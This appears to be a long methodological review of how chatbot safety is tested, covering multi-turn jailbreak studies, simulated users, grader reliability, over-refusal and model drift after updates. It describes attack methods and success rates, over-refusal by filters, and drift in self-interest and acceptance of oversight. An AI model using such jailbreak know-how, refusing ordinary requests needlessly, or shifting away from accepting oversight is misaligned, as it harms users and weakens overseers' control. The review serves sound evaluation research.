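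The tests also can't rank the chatbots, because each faced only one scenario. According to FedScoop, Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. GAO didn't disclose which chatbot produced which result, so the public can't make that comparison. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Outsiders can't check this by repeating GAO's work, because the agency withheld its prompts for safety reasons.

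*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, will hold hearings in January. Hassan said a terrorist could get a concrete plan from an AI platform in less than 12 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators did it within 12 hours, but a less skilled person might take longer or fail.

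### Conversation or extra chances?

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Many researchers say the same of chatbots in general. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% for single messages. It attributes the difference partly to long interactions weakening the model's safeguards.

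But an attacker with five turns also has five chances to succeed. If a single message succeeds 35% of the time, five independent tries in separate conversations would succeed at least once 88% of the time, slightly more often than the five-turn attacks did. The true figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated among a few easy requests. Still, the single-message and five-turn success rates alone are not enough to establish that the conversation added anything.

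*SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes a similar argument about scoring. If any harmful answer in a conversation of $N$ turns counts as a success, the result should be compared with the success rate of single messages given $N$ tries each. *SEMA-Auto* counts only the last answer, so that longer conversations don't get more chances to succeed. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but it would measure harm to users poorly, since a dangerous answer in the third turn is still dangerous if the chatbot refuses in the tenth.

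#### Comparisons with similar effort

A fair comparison of single messages and long conversations would test each request with one conversation of $N$ turns and with $N$ fresh single messages, using an equally capable attacker and the same grader. The number of turns and retries also matters a great deal when comparing multi-turn methods with each other. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five such methods the same number of each in *MT-JailBench*, the ranking changed and some methods lost much of their advantage.

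*David vs. Goliath* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. It tested an attacking model trained either on single messages, with a larger text allowance, or on conversations of up to three turns. The model's best success rates on the hardest tasks were 73.1% with single messages and 77.4% with conversations, so conversation added little. However, the target was an AI agent that could use tools, and a chatbot talking to a distressed person might behave differently.

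In other comparisons, conversations had a clearer advantage over single messages. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested three models as agents that operate a computer screen. For all three, attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points more often in four-turn exchanges than with separate messages, even with protective instructions switched on. Some of that gap could come from extra chances, if one harmful answer out of four was enough to count as a success. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per request in each format and also found conversations more effective. But its single messages came from a different attack method, so they may have been weaker attacks.

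An average can also hide that most of the multi-turn advantage comes from one type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attempts to trick AI agents into making unauthorised payments. Across its seven categories of attack, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, a rate about 14 times as high. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from a single category. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was only about twice the single-turn rate, and this difference could be due to chance, since there were only 18 multi-turn successes and 9 single-turn ones.

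#### Scoring each reply separately

Another way to control for the extra chances to fail is to score each reply separately and check whether later replies fail more often. If a conversation were only a series of independent tries, the tenth reply would be as likely to fail as the first.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests in long conversations. A simulated user kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled each reply. Across the six combinations of model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% for the sixth reply and 15% to 44% for the fifty-first.

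Each first-reply rate comes from only 20 replies, but the later declines are much too large to be due to chance. They are good evidence that, for these models and requests, later replies were less safe and users weren't just getting more attempts at an unsafe reply.

Whether length caused the decline is less clear. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) points out that later turns often contain stronger and better-disguised attacks as well as more history. Salmani and Lewis considered this and found that the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe in later turns, even as the assistant's replies got worse. They take this as a sign that earlier requests and concessions influence the model because they remain in its input. But they caution that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful aim indirectly.

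The team also continued each conversation after the first unsafe reply. A model that has already given part of an answer may keep going, so the later rates partly measure whether a model can recover after a failure. The team also tested the models without any app's safeguards.

#### How much of the history matters

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest user messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get the same result. For two-turn attacks, their reported averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one method and 64% for the other.

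This suggests that many of these attacks depended less on a long history than on a few well-chosen messages at the end. As Wei and colleagues point out, the earlier turns may still have helped the attacker find those messages. But an attacker who starts a new conversation after each refusal can also learn from the chatbot's replies. The replays may slightly understate how much history was needed, because each shortened version gave the model a new chance to fail at random.

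Wei and colleagues also continued attacks that had failed after five turns. With one method, five more turns raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points when the model kept the whole conversation, and by 17.4 points when it kept only a shortened history. Length alone therefore does not explain why safeguards weaken. A long history can evidently help the model keep refusing, perhaps because it contains earlier refusals.

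The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that conversation history can make some models less safe and a test of first replies can't detect this. The size of the effect and the requests it applies to vary. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested how three models judged whether statements were true in conversations of five lengths, and found that the effect of length depended on the model and the kind of conversation. A chatbot can also improve as a conversation goes on, as ChatGPT-5 did by referring users to help more often.

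OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations to reasoning models may have helped with the problem the company described in 2025. But Kirgis and colleagues say that researchers can't test the router at scale because it isn't available through the API. ChatGPT-5's better results in their study aren't direct evidence that the router helped, since the model itself had changed.

Single-question results only roughly predict which chatbot will do best in conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranked models on single questions and on conversations, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73. The model that came sixth on single questions came first in conversations, while another fell from third to eighth.

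### How the simulated user shapes the result

A multi-turn result describes a chatbot's behaviour with a particular kind of user. Kirgis and colleagues told Kimi K2 to play an open-minded "seeker" who trusts the chatbot. The seeker was to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking, but not to start it. For some openings, the team also instructed Kimi K2 to play the character as being in the early stages of mania or easily drawn to conspiracy theories.

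Such a user is likely to magnify differences between chatbots. If an answer encourages a strange idea, the user adopts it and takes it further, which gives the chatbot more to build on in its next answer. If the chatbot pushes back, the idea may go no further. This could partly explain why ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 were similar at first and far apart by the end. The effect may be realistic for a suggestible person, but a sceptical user might have seen much less difference between the two versions.

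Kimi K2 also had instructions not to end the conversation and to revive it if it stalled. Real users can close the app when they are bored, reassured or annoyed. The results for the twentieth turn therefore apply only to people who would stay that long, and the test gives a chatbot no credit for an answer that would have persuaded someone to stop and sleep.

Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. In one conversation with ChatGPT-5, the user, played by Kimi K2, agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently all within the same chat. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout. Kirgis and colleagues reasonably present this as an example of a chatbot that isn't grounded in reality, but they had told Kimi K2 not to act out real-world events, so the simulated user had failed too. Someone who read only the scores would not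 have known that part of the conversation was implausible.

Salmani and Lewis's simulated user, by contrast, had a harmful aim and kept pursuing it for up to 50 follow-up messages. Few ordinary users would go on that long after being refused, so the failure rates late in the conversations are more relevant to determined users than to typical ones. Salmani and Lewis also had each model play both the user and the assistant so that neither side would be more capable, but this meant that each assistant faced a different opponent. A model could get a worse score because it was better at playing the attacker.

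Researchers can check how much the simulated user's persona matters by running the same openings with different personas, such as a trusting user, a sceptical user and a user who gives up after two refusals, and reporting the results separately. They can also keep the personas the same and change the model that plays them. If this change alone alters the ranking of the chatbots, the original ranking partly reflected which model played the user.

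## How answers are scored

A failure rate depends on the rule used to judge the chatbot's replies and on the grader that applies it. Changing either can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the chatbot stays the same.

### One reply under six rules

Suppose a student who hasn't slept for two nights asks a chatbot how to stay awake for a third. It replies: "I can't recommend that. Coffee and a cold room may keep you going for a few hours, but please sleep, and see a doctor if you feel confused." The table shows how six common rules would score this reply.

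| Rule | What the grader looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by keyword | A phrase such as "I can't" | Refused |
| Refusal by meaning | Whether the chatbot declined to help | Not refused |
| Direct answer | Specific information on the question | Direct |
| Harmful content | Information that could enable the risky behaviour, even with a warning | Harmful |
| Complete harmful content | A convincing and specific answer to the whole request | Not complete |
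| Referral | Advice to seek help | Referred |

The harmful-content rule is close to the one the Center for Countering Digital Hate used in October 2026. Under this rule, a sensible reply with one risky sentence scores the same as a reply that gives full instructions.

The McGill audit used a completeness rule. A grader model decided whether each reply was a refusal, then rated how convincing and how specific it was, each from 1 to 5. The score is

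$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{convincing}+\text{specific}-2}{8}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Steel and colleagues counted an attack as successful at 0.75, which a reply rated 4 on both scales just reaches. If the student's reply got 4 for convincingness and 2 for specificity, it would score 0.5 and not count. This rule suits a test of whether determined attackers get what they want. But a chatbot could give vague, partly harmful advice in every conversation and still have a success rate of 0%.

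Tests need to count referrals separately from harmful content. In the audit, the chatbots mentioned a crisis line or similar service in 49 of 84 self-harm conversations. Three of those 49 also contained the full harmful content, compared with about 13 of the other 35. Harmful content was therefore less common in conversations with a referral, but a test that counted only referrals would have passed those three.

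### Safe completion and refusals

Counting refusals made more sense when companies trained models either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company's older models did one or the other depending on how harmful the request seemed. This approach works poorly when the same question could come from someone planning a fireworks display or someone building a bomb.

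OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the model's reply instead of the request. It penalises replies that break the company's policies, more heavily for serious violations, and rewards other replies for being helpful. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives can also earn this reward.

In OpenAI's fireworks example, the older model o3 treated the request as innocent and gave a full technical answer. GPT-5 withheld the technical details but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist. A grader who had to choose between "refused" and "complied" could reasonably give GPT-5's reply either label, and "complied" would count safe help as a failure.

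Scoring each reply as harmful or not avoids that mistake but doesn't measure how severe the harm is. OpenAI reports from its own comparison that GPT-5's unsafe replies were less severe than o3's. If this is right, two models with the same failure rate could pose quite different risks.

In their study of rewording, Zhou and colleagues scored each reply separately on whether the chatbot declined and whether it gave useful harmful content. A simple keyword detector they also tried labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe, while their model grader found average failure rates of about 8% to 13%. The detector also missed most of the gentler refusals.

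### Moderated 18% or 82% of the time

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how Gemini and ChatGPT handle sensitive subjects in the app and through the API. They wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, they sent each one to both chatbots by both routes, producing 400 replies. They used the same opening instruction throughout and started a fresh conversation in the app each time.

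Four graders then looked for moderation, such as warnings, evasions and refusals. Two of the paper's authors worked together as one grader. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small classifier that the team had trained on about 31,000 examples for an earlier study. The team also wanted to use Gemini, but it blocked every request to judge moderation, citing safety.

The paper's summary gives GPT-4o's figure for moderated app replies as 18% for both chatbots. The classifier's figure is 82%. The two graders did different tasks. GPT-4o compared the app's and API's replies to each statement and judged which was more moderated, so 18% is the share of pairs in which the app's reply was more moderated than the API's. The classifier labelled each reply separately as moderated or not.

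The table gives the results of the paired comparisons, as percentages of the 100 pairs for each chatbot.

| Grader and chatbot | App more moderated | API more moderated | Both equally | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Gemini | 6 | 4 | 51 | 39 |
| Authors, ChatGPT | 3 | 1 | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 18 | 9 | 66 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 18 | 13 | 56 | 13 |
| Claude, Gemini | 42 | 6 | 39 | 13 |
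| Claude, ChatGPT | 78 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Adding the "both equally" column to the first column gives GPT-4o's rate for all moderated app replies, which is 84% for Gemini and 74% for ChatGPT. The average, 79%, is close to the classifier's 82%, so most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing figures that measure different things.

Both graders found more moderation in the app overall, but they disagreed about Gemini. The classifier labelled 89% of Gemini's API replies as moderated and 78% of its app replies. For ChatGPT, it labelled 26% of API replies and 86% of app replies as moderated. Reply length may have influenced the classifier, because longer replies have more room for caveats. Gemini's replies were longer through the API and ChatGPT's were longer in the app, which is where the classifier found more moderation for each.

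Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more restrictive than the APIs, but the size of the effect, and even how confident we can be in it, depends on the grader. With Claude as the grader, the app was more moderated in 120 pairs and the API in 11, which strongly supports their conclusion. With GPT-4o, the counts were 36 and 22, a difference that chance would produce nearly one time in ten. When the researchers graded the answers themselves, the counts were only 9 and 5.

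A higher rate isn't clearly better or worse, because the list included both a request for help killing a national leader, which a chatbot should refuse, and a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square, which it should answer.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often just because most replies get the same label. If each labels 90% of replies safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

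$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, a model grader agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of replies, which sounds good, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

In Lipphardt and colleagues' study, agreement (kappa) between the authors and the two model graders ranged from 0.04 to 0.30. The higher values were for whether the two replies conveyed similar information. For moderation, the highest was 0.24.

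The team examined the cases where graders disagreed most. In 54% of them, the reply combined real information with cautions, and graders differed on whether the cautions were moderation or responsible context. In another 43%, the chatbot answered indirectly. Safe completion encourages such replies, so graders may find newer chatbots harder to score than older ones that simply refused.

### Agreement between clinicians

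Researchers usually treat human labels as the correct answers, but experts can disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute training session. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

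Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists consistently applying different standards. One gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for being clear about the chatbot's limits, because they rarely reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave 170 of the replies a 4. The first psychiatrist had given 163 of those 170 a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

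Clinicians agreed much more closely in a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much like kappa, compared with 0.15 for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists.

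The rating form probably explains much of this. It had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians received feedback after each batch. They also all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs the study's authors. A detailed form makes graders more consistent, but its definition of safety may still be wrong, and if it leaves out something important, all the graders will miss it.

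### How well models grade

Bentley and colleagues gave the same form to four model graders. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, and the other three scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The models were consistent when they graded the same conversations five times, but they caught only 77% to 85% of the cases the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

GPT-4o also agreed with clinicians more closely when grading its own conversations (0.92) than when grading Gemini 3's (0.71). Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, and the study found no clear evidence that models favour their own replies. The authors still advise against letting a model grade itself. Steel and colleagues avoided this by using a grader from a company whose products they weren't testing.

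Model graders perform best when the feature they are checking for is obvious. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 64 replies to messages from users with signs of psychosis. Two people without clinical training agreed on the reference labels, using criteria developed with clinicians. Overall agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for the best model grader and 0.74 for a majority vote of three models.

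The vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. A test based on model graders could therefore measure referrals almost perfectly and still miss much of the behaviour that makes a chatbot dangerous to someone losing touch with reality. The figures for individual criteria are rough because there were so few replies, but the gap is large.

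Results on other subjects fit this pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice on regulated subjects such as finance. Zhou and colleagues used openly harmful requests as prompts. When they compared their grader with a human on 185 replies, the kappa for unsafe content was 0.86.

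Graders can also respond to features unrelated to safety, such as a reply's length or whether it comes first in a pair. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger models had less of this bias but still had some. Taking several judgements from the same model added little when it tended to repeat the same mistakes.

### When the grader changes

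Researchers often replace a grader when a newer model comes out. The best evidence on how this affects results comes from grading academic and school work. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), models reviewed conference submissions. Switching to a later version of Claude Opus lowered the acceptance rate by 52 percentage points, and a similar change of Gemini version lowered it by 53. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so a grader can be very consistent between runs and still give quite different results after an update.

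Newer versions of a grading model aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. One model became more lenient, and another showed no clear change on most of the proposals. The third gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its written comments still addressed the details of each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also found no consistent shift toward strictness or leniency across five updates to essay-grading models.

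Safety graders may be more stable than this, especially with simple yes-or-no rules, but assuming so would be risky. If a team tests ChatGPT in January and July and updates its grader in between, a ten-point change in the failure rate could come from ChatGPT or from the grader. The team can separate the two effects by rescoring the January replies with the new grader. Zhang and Yang propose a similar check, with about 200 gradings of a fixed set of examples before anyone relies on a new version.

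### Correcting a failure rate

If researchers know how often a grader makes mistakes, they can correct the rate it reports. They need its sensitivity, $q_1$, which is the share of truly unsafe replies that it flags, and its specificity, $q_0$, the share of safe replies that it passes. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the grader will on average flag a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

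of all replies. The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

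*SARSteer* (2025), a paper about the safety of models that process speech, provides real error rates for an example. People and a model grader labelled the same 500 replies:

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader caught 183 of 186 unsafe replies, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and passed 271 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86.3%. Suppose it then flags 200 of 1,000 replies from a new chatbot, for a reported failure rate of 20%. The corrected rate is

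$$\theta=\frac{0.200+0.863-1}{0.863+0.984-1}\approx 0.074$$

or about 7%. Of the 200 flagged replies, about 127 would be false alarms. This grader agreed with people on 91% of replies and had a kappa of 0.81, yet it would nearly triple the failure rate. False alarms matter so much here because most of the replies are safe, which gives the grader many chances to flag one by mistake.

Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 12% for the corrected rate. The uncorrected interval would be narrower, at about 18% to 23%, but centred on the wrong number. Most of the extra width comes from estimating the specificity from only 314 replies, so labelling more safe replies by hand would narrow the interval more than testing the chatbot further.

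Graders that miss failures make the reported failure rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. If a grader catches 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. A reported rate near zero from such a grader is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

The correction works only if the grader makes mistakes on the new chatbot at the same rates as on the labelled replies. Bentley and colleagues' figures of 0.92 and 0.71 suggest that these rates may not hold from one chatbot to the next, so it's safer to label a sample of replies from each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction can also give an impossible result. If the grader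 in the example had flagged only 10% of replies, the corrected rate would have been negative, and the researchers would have had to check whether the grader's error rates applied.

The formula also treats the human labels as correct. If two psychiatrists label the same replies differently, the formula will produce a different "true" failure rate from each one's labels.

### Chatbots that refuse too much

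Even when every answer is graded correctly, a test that counts only harmful answers can reward the wrong behaviour. A chatbot that refused every message would have a failure rate of zero, but it would be useless, including to someone who needed to know the signs of an overdose or how to help a suicidal friend.

Steel and colleagues chose to measure only harm because they think an audit should measure the failures that the market won't fix. They argue that competition largely corrects excessive caution, since a chatbot that refuses too often loses users to one that doesn't. Companies face no comparable pressure to reduce harm, because they rarely lose the customers their chatbots harm, and often nobody else finds out.

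This is a good reason to give harm priority, but the audit's results make it doubtful that competition will correct excessive caution. Meta AI had one of the lowest rates of successful attacks, at 5%, although its filter mostly reacted to harmless opening messages. Meta builds the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which people use for other reasons, so it may not lose many users by being too cautious.

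Competition also pushes companies mainly toward what most customers want. Few people ask a chatbot about self-harm, so a company might barely notice if those who got an unhelpful reply left. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study worried about replies so cold or generic that the person "closes the chat and doesn't try again".

The omission matters more if regulators start to use such rates. If a company had to keep harmful answers below a fixed limit but faced no penalty for refusing harmless questions, a crude filter might be the cheapest way to comply.

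Testers can guard against this by pairing each risky question with a harmless one on the same subject. A request for a dangerous diet, for instance, could go with a question about what a teenage athlete should eat before a match. Testers would report the share of risky questions that got a harmful answer and the share of harmless ones that the chatbot refused. Lipphardt and colleagues had no harmless questions for comparison and acknowledge that including some would have strengthened their study. In the McGill audit, a refusal rate for harmless questions would have measured how much ordinary conversation Meta AI blocked to reach its 5%.

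## How results change as products are updated

Even a carefully scored failure rate describes a chatbot only as it was during the test. Companies update their chatbots many times a year, often without changing the name, so the ChatGPT someone opens in spring may behave quite differently from the one researchers tested in autumn.

### What can change behind the same name

The table gives examples of changes to ChatGPT, drawn from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

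| What changed | Example | Did OpenAI announce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Served model | GPT-5 Instant, October 3, 2025 | Yes, the same day |
| System prompt | A more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant, January 22, 2026 | Yes, the same day |
| Reasoning time | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, January 10, 2026 | In a note dated February 4 |
| Routing | Continuous retraining of the router on users' behaviour | As a general practice, without dates |

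The late note on reasoning time also covered a mistake that OpenAI had corrected. In January the company unintentionally shortened the model's thinking time in the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want the model to think for longer, and it restored the original time 25 days later. Anyone who tested the setting during those 25 days was testing a configuration OpenAI hadn't meant to release.

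One name can also cover several models at once. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paying users began receiving GPT-6 Sol under the name "GPT-6" on October 7, 2026, and free users began receiving GPT-6 Luna the next day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) started its four-country test of free teen accounts only five days later, so the four accounts may not all have had the same model.

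Age and parental controls can also change, as they did with ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in a blog post. Changes to filters are probably the hardest to follow from outside. In 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues searched the websites of the companies whose chatbots they had tested and found no account of how or when any company had fixed a reported weakness (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024).

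Some changes are faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to an API. Developers kept using the same API address throughout, so they could not have learned from their own software why the answers had changed.

### The same API name, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues, who ran 20-turn conversations with a simulated user open to delusional ideas, also checked whether their API results held over time. They had taken their opening messages from SpiralBench, an automated test with published GPT-5 results from mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. They compared those results for the 14 openings they had used with their own API conversations from early October. The API model name was the same, and GPT-5 graded both sets.

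In August, negative behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as intense as positive behaviour such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API results were about the same on both dates, so the grader or the simulated user probably didn't cause the reversal.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. When research assistants scored the October conversations, positive behaviour was only about 2.6 times as intense as negative (5.05 to 1.95). The paper gives no human scores for August.

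The model name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, doesn't refer to a fixed model. OpenAI's documentation explains that it points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using at the time. The likeliest cause of the reversal is therefore the update of October 3, which OpenAI had designed to improve answers to people in distress. OpenAI later compared the old and new versions on its own tests:

| OpenAI's test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
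|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, no policy broken | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot, no policy broken | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Extremism, no policy broken | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Short factual questions, wrong answers | 49% | 52% |

The largest gain was on the subject closest to Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, but OpenAI deliberately used hard prompts, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller. Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to "early October", so they may have run some conversations before the update reached the API.

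They conclude that behaviour can change dramatically while the model, product, interface and version all stay the same. That goes too far, because the version probably did change, although a researcher who relied on the name would not have known. The table also shows that an update can greatly change a chatbot's answers on one subject and barely affect them on another, so a retest on extremism alone would have found almost no drift.

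### Telling drift from noise

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. The researchers also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

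Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of check a null test and argues that every claim of drift needs one. Suppose a chatbot fails on a prompt with probability $p$ each time, and nothing about it changes between March and June. The chance that one answer from each month gets a different score is

$$2p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 10%, the scores will differ 18% of the time. Finding different scores for 18% of such prompts would not be evidence of drift, because running the March version twice would produce the same rate.

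Later studies have found changes in other products. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to pseudoscience. It found that the default version of Grok on the social network X did not keep a stable position, because the model behind it changed while users kept opening it in the same place. Kaplan also cites Naser's work tracing changes in moral values across successive editions of 14 models. In Kaplan's view, none of the studies of deployed chatbots reports how small a change it could have detected, so a finding of "no drift" from the same methods would be hard to interpret.

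Kaplan's experiments suggest that an overall score can miss a real change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight did. An average over many subjects could hide an update like OpenAI's in the same way.

Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to unrelated test questions stayed about as safe as if all the advice had been correct, even when three-quarters of it was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment can't show whether anything similar has happened in ChatGPT. But it suggests that cutting thinking time could expose behaviour that an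 earlier test missed.

### Health disinformation in 2023 and 2025

In September 2023, Menz and colleagues asked five chatbots to write blog posts making false claims about cancer. The same research group repeated the test between November 27 and 30, 2025, on the successors of those chatbots, plus Grok (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). They used 90 prompts on six false health claims. Thirty asked for disinformation directly, and 60 disguised the request.

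The table gives the number of prompts that produced disinformation.

| Chatbot in 2025 (2023 version, if different) | Direct, September 2023 | Direct, November 2025 | Disguised, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (through Poe) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Gemini (Bard) | 37 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
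| Meta AI (Llama 2 on HuggingChat) | 36 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

Modi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and Gemini seem to have improved on direct requests and that Copilot got worse. Claude's result is the most solid, because it refused everything in both years, including 80 disguised requests in September 2023. Gemini's improvement is the least reassuring, because it still complied with nearly every disguised request. We can't compare that with 2023, because Menz and colleagues tried disguised requests only on chatbots that had refused direct ones.

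#### Differences between the two rounds

Whether Copilot got worse by 2025 depends on which month of 2023 is the starting point. When Menz and colleagues ran a smaller repeat of their test in December 2023, Copilot was already writing the false cancer posts on request, and they could not tell whether Microsoft had removed the safeguard on purpose. Modi and colleagues leave this result out of their comparison. Relative to that result, Copilot's refusal of about half the direct requests in 2025 might be an improvement. ChatGPT had stopped writing the cancer posts in response to direct requests by December 2023, though it still complied on another topic.

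The scoring rule also changed. In 2025 an answer no longer counted as disinformation if it included a clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate. All 40 of ChatGPT's posts counted in 2023, although 37 came with a note that the content was fictional or that the reader should check it with a doctor. Under the 2025 rule, the 2023 count could have been anywhere from 3 to 40, depending on how many of those notes met the new standard. Much of ChatGPT's fall from 100% to zero may therefore be due to the change in scoring.

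The September 2023 figures cover only two false claims about cancer, one involving sunscreen and the other the alkaline diet. Even then, results varied by topic, since Llama 2 wrote the cancer posts but refused to claim that vaccines cause autism. Adding topics that a chatbot is more likely to refuse would lower its failure rate even if its safeguards stayed the same.

The Llama comparison is the weakest of the five because HuggingChat and Meta AI are different products run by different companies. Claude's access route changed too, but Menz and colleagues had checked Claude 2 on Anthropic's own site in 2023 and found similar refusals.

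### How old a finding is when it appears

| Study | Tests | Publication | What happened to the tested versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menz and colleagues | September 2023 | March 20, 2024 | Google had replaced PaLM 2 in Bard by December 2023 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Early October 2025 | 2026 | ChatGPT was using GPT-5.1 by late November 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from it on February 13, 2026 |
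| Modi and colleagues | November 27–30, 2025 | April 20, 2026 | OpenAI had retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026 |
| Wang and colleagues | March 6 to May 24, 2026 | September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, a successor to GPT-5.3 Instant, was in ChatGPT by May 28, 2026 |

The delay was about six months for Menz and colleagues, 20 weeks for Modi and colleagues, at least 12 weeks for Kirgis and colleagues, and three to four months after the last test for Wang and colleagues.

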